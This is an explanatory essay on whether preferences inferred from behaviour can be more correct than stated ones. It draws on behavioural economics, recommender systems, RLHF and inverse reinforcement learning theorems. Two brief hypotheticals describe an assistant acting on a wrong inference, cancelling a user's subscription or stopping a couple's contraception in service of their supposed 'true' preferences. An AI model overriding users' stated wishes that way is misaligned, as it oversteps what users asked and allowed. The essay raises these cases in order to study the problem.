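# Can inferred preferences be more correct than stated ones?

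## What would make an inferred preference more correct than a stated one?

To prefer one thing to another is to favour it over the alternative. Economists, psychologists and philosophers learn about preferences mainly by asking people what they want and watching what they choose, and the answers often disagree with the choices. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had tried and failed within the past year. Anyone who acts on another person's behalf, whether a doctor, the designer of a pension plan or a company that recommends videos, has to decide which evidence to go by. Sometimes the observer sets aside what the person said and concludes that she really wants something else. Whether such a conclusion can be true, and what would make it true, is an old problem in welfare economics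 and moral philosophy that designers of AI systems now face too.

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant that she wants long articles in the evening. The assistant also has her history, which is almost all short videos for the past several weeks. One evening it offers her both, and she watches videos until midnight. The next morning she wishes she had read the articles instead.

Her request is a stated preference, which is what a person says she wants in an answer, an instruction, a rating or a written directive. Her history gives a revealed preference, which is what her choices suggest she wants, taken at face value. An inferred preference is whatever an observer, human or machine, concludes she wants from any evidence, and it need not match either the request or the history. For example, the assistant might combine the two and conclude that she wants articles on Sundays and videos after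 work. An idealised preference is what she would want with better information, reasoning or reflection, which nobody, including her, observes directly. Her wish at breakfast is a later stated preference, so the case involves more than a conflict between what she says and what she does.

A person's choices can also conflict with each other. Beshears and colleagues show why with a small model of a person who overweights the present. Good and bad outcomes that arrive now count in full, while those that arrive *t* periods later are multiplied by β·δ^*t*. If β is ½ and δ is 1, everything in the future counts half. Suppose that starting a long article takes the woman 4 units of effort and gives her 6 units of satisfaction one period later. In the afternoon both are in the future, so she values reading at −½(4) + ½(6) = +1. On the sofa the effort is immediate, so she values it at −4 + ½(6) = −1.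 She plans to read and then doesn't, although her beliefs about articles haven't changed. If she could lock the video app in the afternoon, she would, and that choice would reveal a preference for reading. Beshears and colleagues conclude that such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and that economists can't choose between them without a further normative assumption about what counts as her goal or her mistake.

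### Five standards of correctness

An inferred preference might count as more correct than a person's stated one because it predicts their later choices, it fits their other preferences, they endorse it when shown it, they would hold it if fully informed, or satisfying it would make their life go better.

Prediction is the easiest of these to measure, and on most evenings it favours the videos. Industry has also tended to use this test. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), builders of recommender systems have widely dropped users' own ratings of content because ratings predicted behaviour less well. Similarly, in an experiment on decisions under risk, reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent that had seen people's earlier choices matched their preferences more often than an agent that had only their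 stated preferences. Two well-chosen questions were enough for the first agent to match the second's accuracy.

But a forecast of what she will do tonight is correct only about her behaviour, and it can be just as accurate if she would pay to stop. The answer also depends on which later choices count, since a forecast of her afternoon choices would favour the lock on the video app. And a forecaster can make its own forecast more accurate by influencing what she does, as when an assistant offers only videos and then predicts that she will watch them. Franklin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which recommendations change behaviour and the new behaviour changes preferences.

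Suppose next that the woman pays for two magazines and has told her friends she wants to read more. Her evening videos then seem inconsistent with the other evidence of what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, scholars usually hold that a preference is open to rational criticism only when it is inconsistent with the person's other preferences or commits them to inconsistent conclusions. Some would also consider meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker may wish that he did not want to smoke, and the woman may wish that videos did not tempt her. That wish carries some weight, depending on its strength, but Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

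Fit also depends on how the observer describes the options. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. She is being polite, but her choices appear to break the standard consistency rule that removing an option she did not choose should not change her choice. The woman who reads on the train and watches videos at home may not be inconsistent either, since she may be tired at home.

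An assistant worried about this could ask her. It could tell her that her history suggests she prefers videos and offer to stop suggesting articles. If she agrees, she has endorsed the inference herself. Of the five standards, this one defers most to the stated preference, because the inference replaces it only when she states a new one. But her answer may depend on when the assistant asks. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, imagine a meeting at a technology company whose executives are looking for something to optimise. One executive wants to ask users, in the middle of an activity, whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another wants to measure how much they regret it afterwards. The woman would approve of the videos at eleven at night and reject them at breakfast. The company's ethicist rightly points out that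 a person who regrets one course might have regretted the alternative even more. At breakfast the woman is comparing her actual evening with an imagined one in which she is never tired and the article is never dull.

Requiring full information is meant to keep accidents of timing from deciding which preference is correct. The Stanford entry, following the philosopher Richard Arneson, describes a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, knowing everything relevant, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The woman might learn that most of the articles are padded, which could settle the matter in favor of the videos, or that she forgets the videos within an hour, which could settle it in favor of the articles. Whole theories of welfare rely on this test, although the entry acknowledges that there seems to be no easy way to work out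 a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

The remaining question, whether her life would go better, depends on what makes a life go well. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) sets out the usual three families of theory. If welfare is a mental state such as pleasure, the better evening is the one that feels better, including the morning after. If it consists in having certain goods, such as education or friendship, whether or not one wants them, the articles have an initial advantage. If it consists in satisfying her preferences, the standard is circular, because somebody must first decide which of her preferences to satisfy. A further problem, which the Stanford entry takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people want things for reasons other than their own good. The woman may prefer to read about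 a distant war, even though it would make her gloomier, because she thinks a citizen ought to know about it. An observer who steered her towards something cheerful might judge her welfare correctly but still mistake what she prefers.

The standards give different answers if long articles keep her awake, which she has not noticed but the assistant can tell from her sleep tracker. The best prediction is still that she will choose videos. Her magazines, her talk of reading more and her answer at breakfast still favour articles. With full information, she might want neither and go to bed at ten. That might also be best for her, unless knowledge is among the most important goods in a life. More data would make each answer more precise but would not make them agree, because they answer different questions. So "more correct" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the standard.

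### Fact, knowledge and permission

Arguments about cases like this one tend to confuse three further questions: whether there is a fact about what she prefers, whether an observer can know it, and whether the observer may act on it against what she says. A confident answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to all three.

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about what someone prefers that stated and inferred preferences could get wrong. According to the Stanford entry, many economists hold the behaviourist view that a preference is a pattern in actual or possible choices. On this view, her request is more behaviour to consider alongside the viewing history, and there is no hidden state behind them that either could misreport. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind, which both words and choices can misreport. On a third view, people often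 construct a preference when someone asks for it, so there may have been nothing definite to report before the question. The word itself may contribute to the disagreement. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that welfare economists are deadlocked because they fail to separate two senses of "preference".

One way to settle the question is to stipulate which preferences count as correct. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host is unsure whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. They model a user of an online platform as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to each item and a forward-looking one that cares about the whole session, and they treat the forward-looking self's preferences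 as the person's "actual" preferences. They say that they are adopting this perspective. A critic could keep the same equations, side with the impulsive self instead, and reach the opposite conclusion.

Even a platform run solely for its users' good would struggle to infer from their behaviour what benefits them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can mean that the content has become more valuable to the user's forward-looking self, or that the impulsive self is making more of the decisions. Session length alone does not distinguish the two. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) treats the same difficulty as an estimation problem. Its recommender needs an "enrichment" value and a "temptation" value for each item, neither of which is observable. The proposed method estimates them from behaviour combined with explicit feedback from users, both about items on the platform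 and about what they might do elsewhere. It therefore relies partly on stated preferences, even though their reliability was in question.

Whether an inferred preference is correct is a separate question from whether anyone may act on it. A host might know for certain that his guest will regret eating the chips and still be obliged to give her the bowl when she asks. He might also think there is no fact about what she wants, and move the bowl for the sake of her health. In a fictional meeting written by Lyngs and colleagues, a libertarian objects that it is disrespectful to override a person's present desire for the sake of an inferred ideal one. That objection would apply even if the inference were perfect.

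OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to interpret instructions using context, implicit preferences and any available user history. It lets them push back politely while respecting the user's final decisions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith accept a user's reliance on the model if the user "would endorse [it] on reflection", which appeals to an idealised preference. They also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Both documents give inference a large role in interpreting requests but a much smaller one in overruling them.

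### Why AI raises the stakes

In the 1960s Warren Teitelman developed a philosophy called "Do What I Mean", under which a system should correct users' errors instead of carrying out faulty commands literally. Lyngs and colleagues recount that critics said his programs did what Teitelman meant, rather than what the user meant. Those programs mostly corrected slips at the terminal. Current systems infer what people want from life, and an assistant that can buy, book and write on a user's behalf can act on a wrong inference, for example by cancelling a subscription.

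These systems learn from instructions, behaviour and ratings. They learn from ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains that in reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. With human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements. People rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. That second model is itself an inferred preference, pooled across many raters and already in place before the woman types anything.

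People may rate AI answers highly for qualities other than those they say they value. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, including factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The ratings were at least as strongly associated with features people hadn't been asked about, such as length and formatting, as with the text measures meant to capture the seven qualities. Still, people who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Chen and colleagues count the ratings as revealed preferences because they respond to actual answers, but a rating is also something a person says, so the data used to train assistants don't clearly separate what people say from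 what they choose.

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, lists six things a designer could align an AI system with. His terms distinguish between aims that "doing what the user wants" could refer to.

| Target | What the assistant would offer tonight | An objection that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Anything long, even an insurance policy | Literal obedience can miss the point, as when King Midas got his golden touch |
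| Expressed intentions | A long article of the kind she had in mind | An intention can be irrational or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Short videos | People choose things that harm them, and want less when they have learned to expect little |
| Informed (or "ideal") preferences | What she would pick if rational and informed | The designer must filter the observed preferences, and harmful aims can survive the filter |
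| Interests | What is best for her, perhaps sleep | Her interests do not settle what she is entitled to, or how to weigh them against other people's |
| Values | What the assistant morally ought to offer | People disagree about which values to use |

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, leaving room for the user's direction within moral limits. One of his doubts about revealed preferences is technical. A machine that learns from behaviour has to recover a reward function, which represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation, but many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. Gabriel adds that reliable inference may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational people are, a limit that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann formally proved in 2018. The woman's history fits a reward function on which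 she loves short videos as well as it fits one on which she values reading more but is bad at starting.

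## Can behaviour show what a person really prefers?

Economists and computer scientists both have methods for inferring what people want from what they do. The computer scientists' method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two disciplines independently developed nearly the same mathematics. In the largest real-world application that they know of, a team working on Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

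Any such method needs a rule that links what people value to what they do. If the rule were that people always take the best option, a single slip could mislead the observer. So researchers usually assume that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(*a*) = e^(α·V(*a*)) ÷ Σ e^(α·V(*b*))

Here V(*a*) is the value of option *a*, including the value of whatever it leads to later, and the sum runs over all available options *b*. α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

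Suppose cake is worth 2 to a man, fruit is worth 1, and α is 1. He takes cake with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or about 73%. If α were 3, he would take it 95% of the time. An observer can run the calculation in reverse. If the man takes cake at 73 meals out of 100, the log odds, ln(73/27), are about 1, so α times the difference in value must be about 1. The difference might be 1 with α at 1, or ½ with α at 2, but either way he values cake more than fruit.

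That last step relies on α being positive. If cake is worth −2 to the man, fruit is worth −1, and α is −1, the formula again gives 73%, but this man tends to choose what he likes less. Nobody thinks people are like this, but the 100 meals fit him just as well, so the observer must have a reason other than the meals for ruling him out.

Even with α positive, the ambiguity Gabriel pointed out remains, because many reward functions fit the same choices. Rawat and Rust construct one that always fits by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If a man walks down a dull street every day to reach his favourite cafe, this method gives a reward function on which he enjoys the street. It fits his walks perfectly but gives wrong predictions once the cafe moves. Watching him in new surroundings helps. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao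 and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person's choices depend on those rewards.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

An observer who doesn't know how rational a person is can't work out that person's preferences from behaviour alone, however long they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p, where the planner is the process, with all its biases, that turns R into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. So p(R) = π, and the observer has to work out both p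 and R from π. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows all of π and everything about the environment, so further watching would add nothing.

Their first theorem has two halves:

1. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. If a planner can produce π at all, there is a reward function from which it produces π.

A planner that ignores its input and produces π from every reward function proves the first half, since it gives p(R) = π for any R. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce π only if some reward function leads it to. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and the planner they use for the first half is odd, but it shows that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. They see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought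 to be from what is without extra assumptions.

Suppose the man now always chooses cake over fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. The table applies these pairs to him, and its last row adds a more familiar explanation.

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How he chooses | What an assistant maximising his reward would serve |
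|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | He takes cake whatever he values | Either |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | He takes the option with the highest immediate reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | −1 | 0 | He takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | Fruit |
| Weak will | 0.5 | 0.8 | He values fruit more but gives in to sweet things | Fruit |

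All four explanations predict cake at every meal, so observing more meals cannot change their relative probabilities. The second is his revealed preference taken at face value, and the evidence does not favour it over the others.

In physics a tie like this would be harmless. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favour Einstein's, but an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, yet an AI system that maximised one might do something terrible according to the other. A commenter on the post describes a man who drinks coffee every day. An observer might decide that he would rather not drink it and does so by mistake. With a different theory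 of mistakes, the observer could decide that he really wants heroin and that never trying it is his mistake, since he would presumably want more after the first dose.

How badly could an assistant do if it had no idea which explanation was right? Armstrong and Mindermann answer in terms of regret, which is the difference between the best result available by the person's real reward function and the result the assistant actually gets:

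Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

The assistant's regret is V*(R) − V^π(R), where V^π(R) is the reward its policy π can expect to earn for the person under the reward function R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function. If the assistant must serve either cake or fruit at dinner, and each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to the person, the largest possible regret is 2, from serving a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Always serving cake risks a regret of 2, and so does always serving fruit. Tossing a coin is safest because it keeps the worst-case regret lowest. If one dish is worth 1 and the other −1, the coin earns 0 on average when 1 was possible, so the regret is 1, half the maximum.

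In the reviews NIPS published in 2018, one referee pointed out that this bound already appeared in work by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on corrupted reward signals. The bound also concerns only the worst case. An assistant that thought people were unlikely to eat what they hate could expect to do much better than the coin, but it could not have learned that belief from π.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

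When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't rule out the anti-greedy cake eater, even though that explanation looks contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function.

If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy π, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A few extra lines are enough to turn that program into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the extra lines ignore the reward and follow π. For the greedy planner, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore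 about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be.

A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give anchoring as an example, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable planner would have to include such figures and specify how much of each price was error. Suppose π takes a million bits to describe, a degenerate pair adds 100 bits and the believable pair adds 1,000. A rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would then make the degenerate pair 2^900 times as probable as the believable one.

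Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that believable explanations are longer. A NIPS referee called this a strong assumption that their draft did not justify, but found their reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Even without the conjecture, an observer who had found the true explanation could not use simplicity to tell it apart from its exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed, because the two reversals cancel out, and reversing them adds only a couple of minus signs.

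The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the believable explanation has the one-character program "0" and every other explanation is very long. Choosing the shortest program would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it. How to tell a reasonable language from a rigged one is an open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that a language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

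### Asking the person

Asking the man what he wants doesn't solve the problem, because his answers are behaviour too. Suppose he says, while eating cake, that he would rather be eating fruit. That remark is already part of π, which covers what he would say in reply to any question as well as what he would eat. The theorem therefore applies to his words and his meals together, and every reward function still fits them.

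A man who says he prefers fruit but eats cake may want fruit, as he says, and give in to temptation. He may also want cake and say otherwise to seem health-conscious, or honestly believe that he wants fruit and be wrong. An observer can ask him whether he means it, but his answer will be one more piece of behaviour that fits all three explanations. To treat his remark as evidence that he wants fruit, the observer has to assume that he knows what he wants and is trying to say so. That assumption is usually sensible, but it is about how his behaviour relates to his preferences, so the observer can't infer it from the behaviour itself. The observer still needs it when comparing the man's words with his meals, because the comparison shows that they conflict but not which of them contains the error.

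The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the difficulty with what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do, including what they would say, after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano calls the problem easy because real observers have far less to work with, but he thinks it remains wide open.

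Christiano also explains why better prediction won't solve the problem. With a perfectly accurate model of a person, an AI system can imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, it also needs a model of her mistakes, which determines which parts of her behaviour it should drop. He calls this error model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply one, because it scores models by how well they predict, and the anti-greedy explanation predicts perfectly. He suspects that cognitive science might eventually show that the question of what a person wants "wasn't well defined". The problem is less serious in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a crude error model is good enough. He doubts that a crude model will be enough for designing a city or running a company.

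### What assumptions make possible

An observer willing to make assumptions can infer much more than revealed preference allows. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that infers what someone likes while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. They tested it on a simple map where an imaginary character walks around looking for somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store.

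Like the woman who planned to read and then watched videos, the character can abandon a plan when a temptation is close. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures her impatience. Suppose that *k* = 1, and that a donut gives her 6 units of pleasure on arrival and takes away 4 a step later, while the cafe gives her 2 on arrival and 4 more a step later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 2 and the cafe is worth 6. She starts 3 steps from the donut store and 5 from the cafe, where the donut is worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7 to her and the cafe is worth 2/6 + 4/7 = 0.9, so she sets off for the cafe. On the way she passes the door of the donut store. There the donut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.7, so she goes in for the donut.

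Evans and colleagues call a character "naive" if she doesn't foresee this. A "sophisticated" character predicts her own weakness and may take a longer route to the cafe to avoid the store. The program compares many possible characters, each with her own tastes, beliefs, impatience, self-knowledge and degree of randomness. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed steps and adjusts that character's probability accordingly.

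In the main test, the same character ate at a donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking the long way round on the cafe trip. A revealed preference count favours donuts by two to one. But a donut lover would have had little reason to take the detour, while someone who preferred the cafe but didn't trust herself to resist donuts would have had a good one. The program's estimate of the probability that she preferred the cafe was 59%, plus or minus 5 points. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as random error. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said that she preferred the cafe.

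This support is weaker than it may sound, because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points and so is compatible with an even split. The two percentages also measure different things, a degree of confidence and a share of people. A separate experiment with 120 people gives clearer evidence that onlookers think in terms of temptation. Participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the character's route, even though they had already seen her go to the cafe twice.

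The program's conclusion depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them can change the answer:

- **Beliefs.** The character may be wrong about which places are open, but she updates her beliefs correctly on whatever she sees. If the noodle shop is closed and she might not know it, the long way round also fits someone who wanted noodles. One participant gave exactly this explanation of the route.
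- **Available options.** The program knows the whole map and every place she could have gone. If there were a bakery that only she knew about, its inferences could be badly wrong.
- **Type of bias.** The only systematic errors it considers are false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, with everything else treated as random. Its characters have fixed tastes, so it has no way to represent someone who likes a change, although two donuts and one cafe meal would suit her very well.
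- **What counts as the preference.** The program treats her undiscounted values as what she really prefers, and her impatience as a flaw in how she pursues it. With the same equations, another observer could treat the impatience as part of what she wants.

The program's conclusions depend mostly on the last of these, which is a normative assumption. Beshears and colleagues found that economists need this kind of assumption when a person's choices conflict, and economists have proposed several general definitions of a mistake to supply one. Evans and colleagues could not check their assumption independently, because the character was imaginary and had no preferences beyond those that observers attributed to her. They tested the program by whether its conclusions matched people's, and they say that finding an alternative to this standard is a priority.

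### When the model of bias is slightly wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of human bias, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that there is often no guarantee that the distortion will be small. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated.

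Skalse and Abate found that an observer who is wrong about α, the person's reliability, will still recover the right ranking, as in the cake and fruit example. But with the standard models, if the observer is even slightly wrong about either how steeply the person discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

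An invented example shows how such a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose a woman doesn't care whether she passes through a certain room on her way across the house, and the other rewards in her day are around 1. One possible reward function gives her 900 for entering the room and takes away 1,000 when she leaves a step later. If she values each step at 0.90 of the one before, the visit is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The reward function then correctly predicts her indifference, so an observer who assumed a rate of 0.90 would have no reason to reject it. But if her true rate is 0.91, the visit is worth 900 − 910 = −10, and the same reward function describes someone who would go far out of her way to avoid the room.

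Small errors in the data can have a similar effect. At α = 1, a man who values cake 0.001 more than fruit takes it 50.025% of the time, and a man with the opposite preference takes it 49.975% of the time. No realistic record of their meals would be enough to tell them apart. An assistant that always served the dish with the higher inferred value would serve one of them the wrong dish every day, although he would lose very little.

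These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, and typical errors may be much smaller. An observer who refused to consider rewards of 900 for entering a room would avoid the first problem. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidates might help, as long as the limits don't exclude the true reward function. Experiments suggest that the danger is real. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models led to smaller ones. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that being wrong about which options a person had could sometimes be catastrophic.

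*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) identifies another assumption that can fail. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a driver has noticed everything on the road. If she crosses a patch of ice because she didn't see it, the standard method can account for her route by adding a bonus for driving on ice to her reward function. The paper warns that a sensible-looking reward function of this kind may always exist. An observer who checked only whether the reward function fitted the driving might never discover that attention was the problem.

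People also change how they behave as they learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to model human error assume that the way a person behaves stays fixed over time. Under that assumption, someone who tries three restaurants before settling on a fourth would appear to have liked the first three a little. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on whether these people choose poorly because they hold false beliefs or because they can't work out the best option.

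One proposed solution is to learn about people's errors from tasks where their goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behaviour on such tasks and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a similar strategy in a study of professional tennis. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, counted a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and used the players' serves to infer what they believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs led the players to serve less well than they could have. This is persuasive because hardly anyone doubts that professionals want to win, but the researchers assumed that goal rather than inferring it from the serves. Applying a system trained on such cases more widely would also require assuming that people make the same kinds of errors when choosing between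 cake and fruit, or between careers, where nobody can supply the correct answers in advance.

### Shared judgement, brains and evolution

People infer each other's preferences every day, often from a few minutes of behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, because their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls inferring preferences "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Engineers could extract the assumptions that people already use, such as that being drunk impairs judgement, and build them into the machine instead of working them out from first principles.

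Armstrong's example is Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think it unlikely that he has the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he does have them, and want to flatter him by losing. Most people would expect to find out which by watching how she responds when he flirts or by hearing what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong argues that such evidence distinguishes the two motives only for an observer who already interprets Alice as a human being. An agent could want Bob and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants the money. People don't take this possibility seriously because nobody they know is like that.

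A commenter objected that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, because the assumptions are also hidden in people's heads and behaviour is compatible with many versions of them. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but didn't think either task was impossible. The commenter also worried that a machine that copies an observer's judgements would copy the observer's mistakes, such as judging that someone wants X when she actually wants Y. Armstrong asked what it could mean to say that she "actually" wants Y. In his view, the assumptions people use to interpret each other are part of the definition of human values.

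By this reply's standard, an inferred preference is correct if it matches what human observers would conclude. But this standard is stipulated, and it rules out some mistakes by definition, since nobody could discover that everyone had misread a person. It also doesn't settle cases where observers disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. And when Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about the donuts and the cafe, 46% disagreed with the rest despite their shared human assumptions.

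Another reply is to look inside the person. The theorem concerns what can be learned from a policy, and two people with the same policy might have different brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short programs for Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who read the code would say that the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. Armstrong also expects that neuroscience could establish whether people who describe anchoring as a bias really see it that way, although he places this mainly at the "science fiction" end of what is possible.

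Reading the code works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. A brain has no named variables, so a neuroscientist would have to decide what each pattern of activity represents and which patterns count as the person's own preferences. A commenter on Armstrong's post notes that a brain thinking about someone else's wishes represents those wishes too. Armstrong answers by defining the raw material of people's preferences as the mental labels they apply when they imagine a situation and label some outcomes as better than others. He would later propose a way to combine these preferences. On this view, reflexes don't express values. The definition is plausible, and if we accept it, evidence about brains could show which of two people with identical behaviour prefers fruit. But a scientist has to choose a definition before interpreting that evidence,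 and one who thought that preferences lie in what moves people to act, not in what they imagine, could reach a different conclusion from the same scans.

Evolution is surely the wrong standard for what a person really prefers, though it might seem to have the advantage of not depending on anyone's definition. Some apparent biases may be efficient ways of using a limited brain in the environment where it evolved, and if so, an observer could work out what the brain was designed to achieve. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success. By that standard, a couple who use contraception because they don't want children are making a mistake, and an assistant that served their "true" preferences would try to stop them using it. Christiano says this isn't the answer anyone is looking for, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are certainly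 not the same as evolution's. They could not have learned this from biology, and they reject the evolutionary standard because they already have a view about what people want.

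## Can inconsistent choices be corrected into true preferences?

Many economists supply the missing normative assumption by treating inconsistency as a sign of error. When a person's choices contradict each other because of a detail that shouldn't matter, these economists conclude that she has made a mistake and try to work out what she would have chosen without it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this approach preference purification, a term taken from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. If it works, an observer can tell someone that she really wants something other than what she said or chose, and can claim to be judging by her own standards.

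In the best-known example, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria director who has to arrange the food, knowing that customers take more of whatever she displays prominently. She can't give them what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on her arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves". In their book *Nudge* (2008), they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

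Thaler and Sunstein say that the customers have no settled preference between the foods, since the display affects what they take. Yet they then ask the director to satisfy a preference that doesn't depend on the display. The preference has to be independent of the display to guide her, but Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein never defend the assumption that such a preference exists.

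Hausman gives purification a more careful defence. He defines preferring fruit to cake as judging fruit to rank higher after thinking about everything one takes to be relevant, so preferences, like other judgements, can be mistaken. He thinks people's preferences are useful evidence of what makes their lives go well when those preferences are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, though he doesn't believe that satisfying preferences is itself what makes lives go well. He therefore thinks economists should try to remove distortions such as overconfidence, inertia, inattention and addiction before weighing the costs and benefits of a policy.

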